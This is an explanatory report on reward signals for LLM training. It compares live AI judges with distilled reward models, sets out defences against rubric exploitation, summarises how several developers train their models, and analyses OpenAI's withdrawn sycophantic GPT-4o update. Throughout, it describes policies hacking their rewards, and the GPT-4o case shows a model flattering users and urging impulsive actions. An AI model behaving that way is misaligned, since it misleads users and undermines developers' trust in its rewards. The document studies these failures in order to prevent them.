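Developers can call the judge live on every response, or have it label pairs once and train a reward model to imitate it. The live judge can cost much more. In a run of 600 steps with 32 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt, suppose the judge reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 for each response. At the prices listed in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini would cost about $180 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about $4,100. The stronger model could instead label 50,000 pairs once for about $1,000, if it read 4,000 tokens per pair. Developers with a limited budget may therefore have to choose between a weak live judge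 and a reward model trained on better labels.

Self-hosted judges can be slow too. Scoring the checklist data took 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs, while training the policy took about three hours. Using five ratings per item instead of 25 cut the scoring time to 40 hours and kept much of the benefit.

A live judge should handle unfamiliar responses better than a trained reward model, because it can check them directly against the criteria. The reward model has to extrapolate, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* suggests this is part of why small wording changes can shift its scores. In the checklist study, the Skywork model gave 33.1 to one good sentence containing the word "dense" and 8.0 to another, while the checklist judge gave both about 97. But without a checklist, the judge gave full marks to both a correct Spanish translation and a string of gibberish.

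These examples compare a judge with a reward model trained on other labels. Lee and colleagues' small-judge experiment is a closer test, and training with the live judge produced the better policy. Trained reward models can still be more accurate on fixed test pairs. On the difficult chat pairs in RewardBench, a test of reward models, Skywork chose the better response 89.9 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for the checklist judge.

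The policy can exploit either kind of scorer. A distilled reward model inherits the judge's biases, and Mahmoud and colleagues' weak live judge became less reliable as the policy learned what the judge overrated. A rubric at least lets developers see which criteria the judge is crediting wrongly.

Known biases may be easier to train out of a reward model than to remove from someone else's model used as a live judge, because a developer can usually change only the judge's prompt. For reward models, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) proposes adding training pairs in which the response with the overrated feature is marked as worse.

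### Defences against exploitation

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B was the most effective defence in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. It stopped wrong credits from increasing and reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

Stopping early also helps, if developers can tell when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely those responses become when the rubric is removed. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric unprompted. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's rubric score peaked. But with the stronger judge, it kept narrowing to the end of training, even though the panel preferred the starting model when judging without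 the rubric. The signal can therefore detect only that a policy has stopped improving on the rubric, not that the rubric is incomplete.

Yang and colleagues instead remove a random part of the rubric at each step, so that no criterion earns points every time. They score all responses to a prompt against the same shortened rubric, which keeps the scores comparable. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to measure quality on separate benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The table gives Claude's scores in per cent, with the late score averaged over steps 400 to 600.

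| Criteria removed at each step | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Without this defence, responses late in training were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. Removing criteria slowed the decline but hardly changed the peak score in medicine. In science, stopping the run without the defence at its best point would have beaten the late scores of the runs with it by ten points or more. The method is therefore most useful when developers can't afford a better judge to tell them when to stop. Removing similar criteria together worked even better, because otherwise a near-copy of a removed criterion can keep rewarding the same trick. However, giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most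 lowered the late medical score to 27.0.

When Li and colleagues tried random removal with rewards for correctness, brevity and negative answers, the policy still exploited the two easier rewards, brevity and negative answers, and correctness fell sharply. Yang and colleagues' own analysis suggests why. Removing criteria at random shrinks all the advantages by the same factor on average, before GRPO rescales them, so an easy reward remains easier to pursue.

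*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts, which could fix gaps that a better judge would not. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the logs during training and looks for shortcuts that spread over time. Its estimate of when exploitation began was within 16 steps in five of six runs, and off by 82 steps in the sixth, where the shortcut spread slowly. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed half of the cases. The agent had to find only one planted bias in each run, but a real judge may have many. A developer also still has to correct the reward after the agent detects a shortcut.

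## What developers report about deployed models

Developers of deployed models seldom use only one of the three methods. Some train a model with DPO and then with reinforcement learning against an AI judge. Others combine AI labels, user feedback and automatic checks into one reward.

Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, is an early example of iterative DPO at full scale. After pretraining, Meta ran six rounds of training. In each round, people compared responses from the latest models. Meta used these comparisons to retrain a reward model, trained the policy to imitate good responses selected with that reward model, and then trained the policy on the comparisons with DPO. Both the responses and the labels were therefore new in each round, as Kim and colleagues' theory requires. Meta also tried on-policy algorithms such as PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed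 better, especially at following instructions.

Newer recipes rely more on reinforcement learning and AI judges. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an unusually full account, because the institute also publishes its training data. Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, describe their methods in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *Kimi K2.5* (2026). For DeepSeek-V4, a later model, the table draws on a short summary by DeepSeek and a blog post by Kili Technology, a data-labelling company. The GPT-4o row comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains why the company withdrew an update to ChatGPT. The table covers open-ended tasks, although the developers also trained these models on tasks that a program can check.

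| Model | Who judges | Age of the responses | Loss | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | People | New each round | DPO | General requests |
| Olmo 3 Think, second stage | Nobody: the larger model's response counts as better | Fixed, from two other models | DPO | Chat and safety |
| Olmo 3 Think, third stage | An AI judge, live | New, sometimes from several versions of the policy | Variant of GRPO | Chat |
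| DeepSeek-R1 | Reward models, one of them trained on an AI judge's labels | New every 16 updates | GRPO | Helpfulness and safety |
| Kimi K2 | The model itself, with rubrics | New | Squared error on scores | Creative writing and open questions |
| Kimi K2.5 | AI judges with rubrics | New | Policy gradient with a group baseline | Chat, coding, search and design |
| DeepSeek-V4 | An AI judge with rubrics | New | GRPO, then distillation | Tasks that are hard to verify |
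| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Several reward signals, including users' ratings | New | Reinforcement learning, algorithm not disclosed | ChatGPT conversations |

Kimi K2's loss shows how close the methods can be. For each response, it penalises the squared difference between the advantage and τ · log(π / π_old), where π_old is the policy that wrote the response and τ is a constant. The log term has the same form as DPO's implicit reward. The policy learns from fresh responses and from the size of each score, as in GRPO, but its loss is built on the equation behind DPO.

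### DPO before reinforcement learning

The Olmo 3 Think models reason at length before answering. Their developers trained them first to imitate good answers, then on fixed preference pairs with DPO, and finally with reinforcement learning.

The DPO stage needed no judge. For each of 200,000 prompts, the researchers took one response from Qwen3 32B and one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, and labelled the larger model's response as better. These labels avoid judge bias, but they favour every habit that the larger model has and the smaller one lacks, useful or not.

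The researchers tested two uses of the same responses on a 7-billion-parameter development version that averaged 70.3 per cent on ten benchmarks. Imitating Qwen3 32B's responses lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Sharma and colleagues, however, had found that imitating a strong model worked at least as well as learning from its preferences. The results probably differ because of the models' earlier training. Sharma and colleagues' models had learned from a weaker teacher, whereas the Olmo researchers suspect that their model had already trained on better answers than Qwen3 32B's. The Olmo result also fits Pan and colleagues' formula, in which DPO learns from whatever is more common among preferred responses than among rejected ones.

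The researchers explain their use of both methods with a second comparison, in which they ran reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps on a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the DPO stage.

| Training after imitation | Average of ten benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 70.1 |
| DPO | 72.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

Each figure comes from a single run, and all ten benchmarks have answers that a program can check. The evidence on open-ended chat is less favourable. The next table shows results for the 32-billion-parameter model at successive points in training. The last row is the version released as Olmo 3.1. IFBench automatically tests how well a model follows precise instructions.

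| Stage | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | IFBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 69.1 | 37.0 |
| DPO | 78.6 | 34.4 |
| 750 steps of reinforcement learning | 74.2 | 47.6 |
| 2,300 steps of reinforcement learning | 69.1 | 68.1 |

Reinforcement learning almost doubled the larger model's IFBench score but erased its entire AlpacaEval gain from DPO. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, because repeated AlpacaEval evaluations of one model typically differ by about 1.2 points. About a fifth of the prompts in this stage were chat requests, for which Qwen3 32B scored each response between 0 and 1, sometimes using a reference answer. This chat training apparently didn't prevent the drop, although the 7-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score rose slightly over the same stage, from 50.6 to 52.1 per cent. The larger model may have become worse at chat, or it may only have moved away from the style that AlpacaEval's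 judge rates highly.

The researchers also removed the KL penalty, and *Olmo 3* states that this did not lead to over-optimisation. That may be true of the checkable rewards, which were used for most of the training. For chat, a KL penalty would have kept the policy closer to the DPO model, which scored 78.6.

### Choices made for cost

The Olmo researchers say they often chose a method because it was affordable. For the 32-billion-parameter model, 20 machines generated responses and eight trained the policy, and the training machines still spent three-quarters of their time waiting. In one typical run, training took 125 seconds of a 1,000-second step.

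Better software cut the 7-billion-parameter run from 15 days to six. Updating the weights while responses were still being generated saved the most time. This meant a response could start under one version of the policy and finish under a later one, but reported accuracy did not fall.

Because of cost, the researchers also tested algorithm changes mainly on mathematics and could not try every combination of data and algorithm. They reused the smaller model's data mixture for the 32-billion-parameter model because they lacked time and compute. They stopped the larger model's longer run at 2,300 steps for lack of compute, while performance was still improving. They did not use an AI judge to label pairs for the Think models, partly because too few open reasoning models existed to supply varied responses.

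Other developers give similar reasons. Meta cited DPO's lower compute requirements, and Kili Technology reports that DeepSeek-V4's AI judge reduces the need for large-scale human annotation. A method's popularity among developers may therefore reflect the available hardware, software and labels more than the quality of the answers it produces.

### Stopping before the reward fails

DeepSeek-R1's developers limited training against a preference reward because they found that more steps against it could lead to reward hacking. The model's last stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. For the first 1,300, the rewards came mainly from rules that checked mathematics, code and logic. The developers added general requests and preference rewards only in the last 400 steps.

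To collect training data for the reward model, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, compare two responses to each request four times, with the responses in random order. They averaged the results, discarded pairs with similar scores, and balanced the lengths of the winning and losing responses across the dataset. They then trained the reward model on the remaining 66,000 pairs. They trained a separate model to score safety, using 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe.

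These precautions address position bias, length bias and some of the noise, but not any other biases in DeepSeek-V3's judgments. Discarding close pairs may also have made the reward model worse at distinguishing good responses from very good ones.

The main protection was the 400-step limit, because the KL penalty could not have restrained the policy much. Its coefficient was 0.001 in the first stage of reinforcement learning, and the last stage kept most of the same settings. In GRPO, a coefficient that small can lower a token's advantage by at most 0.001.

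Over the whole last stage, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard, but only from 78.1 to 79.8 on a mathematics competition. The preference reward probably caused most of the chat improvement, since an earlier stage of reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning had raised AlpacaEval by 5.7 points and lowered Arena-Hard by 3.8. Some of the gain may be specific to the tests, because DeepSeek-V3 labelled the training pairs using Arena-Hard's own prompt format. The reward model was therefore trained on verdicts from a judge given much the same instructions as the benchmark's judge. DeepSeek did not publish a version trained on the same data with iterative DPO, so it is unclear from these scores whether GRPO was the better choice.

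*DeepSeek-R1* reports that for writing and other tasks without a reliable reward, the developers used human annotation to create examples for the model to imitate and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. They describe longer training on such tasks as an open problem.

#### Several rubrics instead of one

Moonshot tried to make the reward harder to exploit. Kimi K2 judged its own responses in pairs, using general rubrics on qualities such as clarity, rubrics against known ways of exploiting the reward, and rubrics that people had written for particular tasks. One rule forbade opening with a compliment to the user, and another forbade explaining why the response was good. Moonshot also kept training the judge on fresh responses to checkable tasks, hoping to make its subjective judgments more accurate too.

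The rubrics penalised disclaimers and rewarded direct answers. As a side effect, they could favour a confident response where a cautious one would be more honest. This could be a serious fault when, for example, a user is deciding whether to contest her father's will.

For Kimi K2.5, Moonshot extended AI judging from conversation to coding, web search and the production of documents and other artefacts. The judges score qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and appearance, using several alternative rubrics to limit reward hacking. This should help when the rubrics have different flaws, because a trick that earns points under one will often fail under another, but it cannot help with a fault that none of them penalises.

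The quality of the judging matters even more in *Kimi K2.5* because the loss penalises the policy for moving away from the version that generated the current batch, but has no term for its distance from the starting model. Consistent judging errors can therefore compound.

#### Merging specialists

For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models using imitation and then GRPO, and merged them into one model by on-policy distillation. In this last stage, the merged model writes a response, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the specialists. Kili Technology reports that there were more than ten specialists.

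On-policy distillation trains the merged model on fresh responses but does not maximise a reward, so the model cannot learn new ways to exploit a judge. It can still learn existing ones from the specialists, such as padding.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The clearest public case of a reward error reaching users is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it over 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode.

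The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a description of sycophancy as "tailoring responses to exploit quirks in the human evaluators". By that description, sycophancy is a form of reward hacking that exploits flaws in people's judgements.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

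#### The added reward signals

OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models by reinforcement learning on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

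OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company noted that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. In its first statement, it had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose the grieving user has quarrelled with her brother over their father's estate and wants to send him a furious letter tonight. One reply suggests waiting until morning, and another cheers her on. The primary signal scores the cautious reply 0.6 points higher, and each of two new changes shifts the total by 0.4 points towards the cheering one. If the reference model gives both replies equally often and β is 0.1, the best policy suggests waiting in

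- 99.8 per cent of cases with neither change,
- 88 per cent with either change alone,
- 12 per cent with both.

Testing each change separately would reveal a modest decline and give little warning of the reversal.

#### What the tests missed

OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the release process.

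OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. A policy that learns to get thumbs-up by agreeing with people should do well on a test that counts thumbs-up, so the test was unlikely to expose this error. The same problem arises when a reward model and a benchmark's AI judge share a bias, but here the shared bias came from users.

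Some expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

Newer ratings would not have solved the problem, because they would have had the same bias towards agreeable replies.

The episode is weaker evidence about which change did the damage, because OpenAI withdrew the whole update at once and did not publish a version trained without the thumbs signal. OpenAI also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not disclose how it weighted the signals or which training algorithm it used, so outsiders cannot tell whether a stronger KL penalty or a different loss would have prevented the failure.

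#### What OpenAI changed

Most of the changes concerned how OpenAI decides whether to release a model. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and try some updates with volunteers first. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised to announce such changes in future, along with their known limitations.

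OpenAI said it would refine its training methods to steer models away from sycophancy and give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. That should be a better target than an immediate thumbs-up, since the user who sent the furious letter may regret it by the following week. But training cannot wait a week to score each response, so it would need a model that predicts long-term satisfaction, and the policy could exploit that prediction like any other proxy reward.
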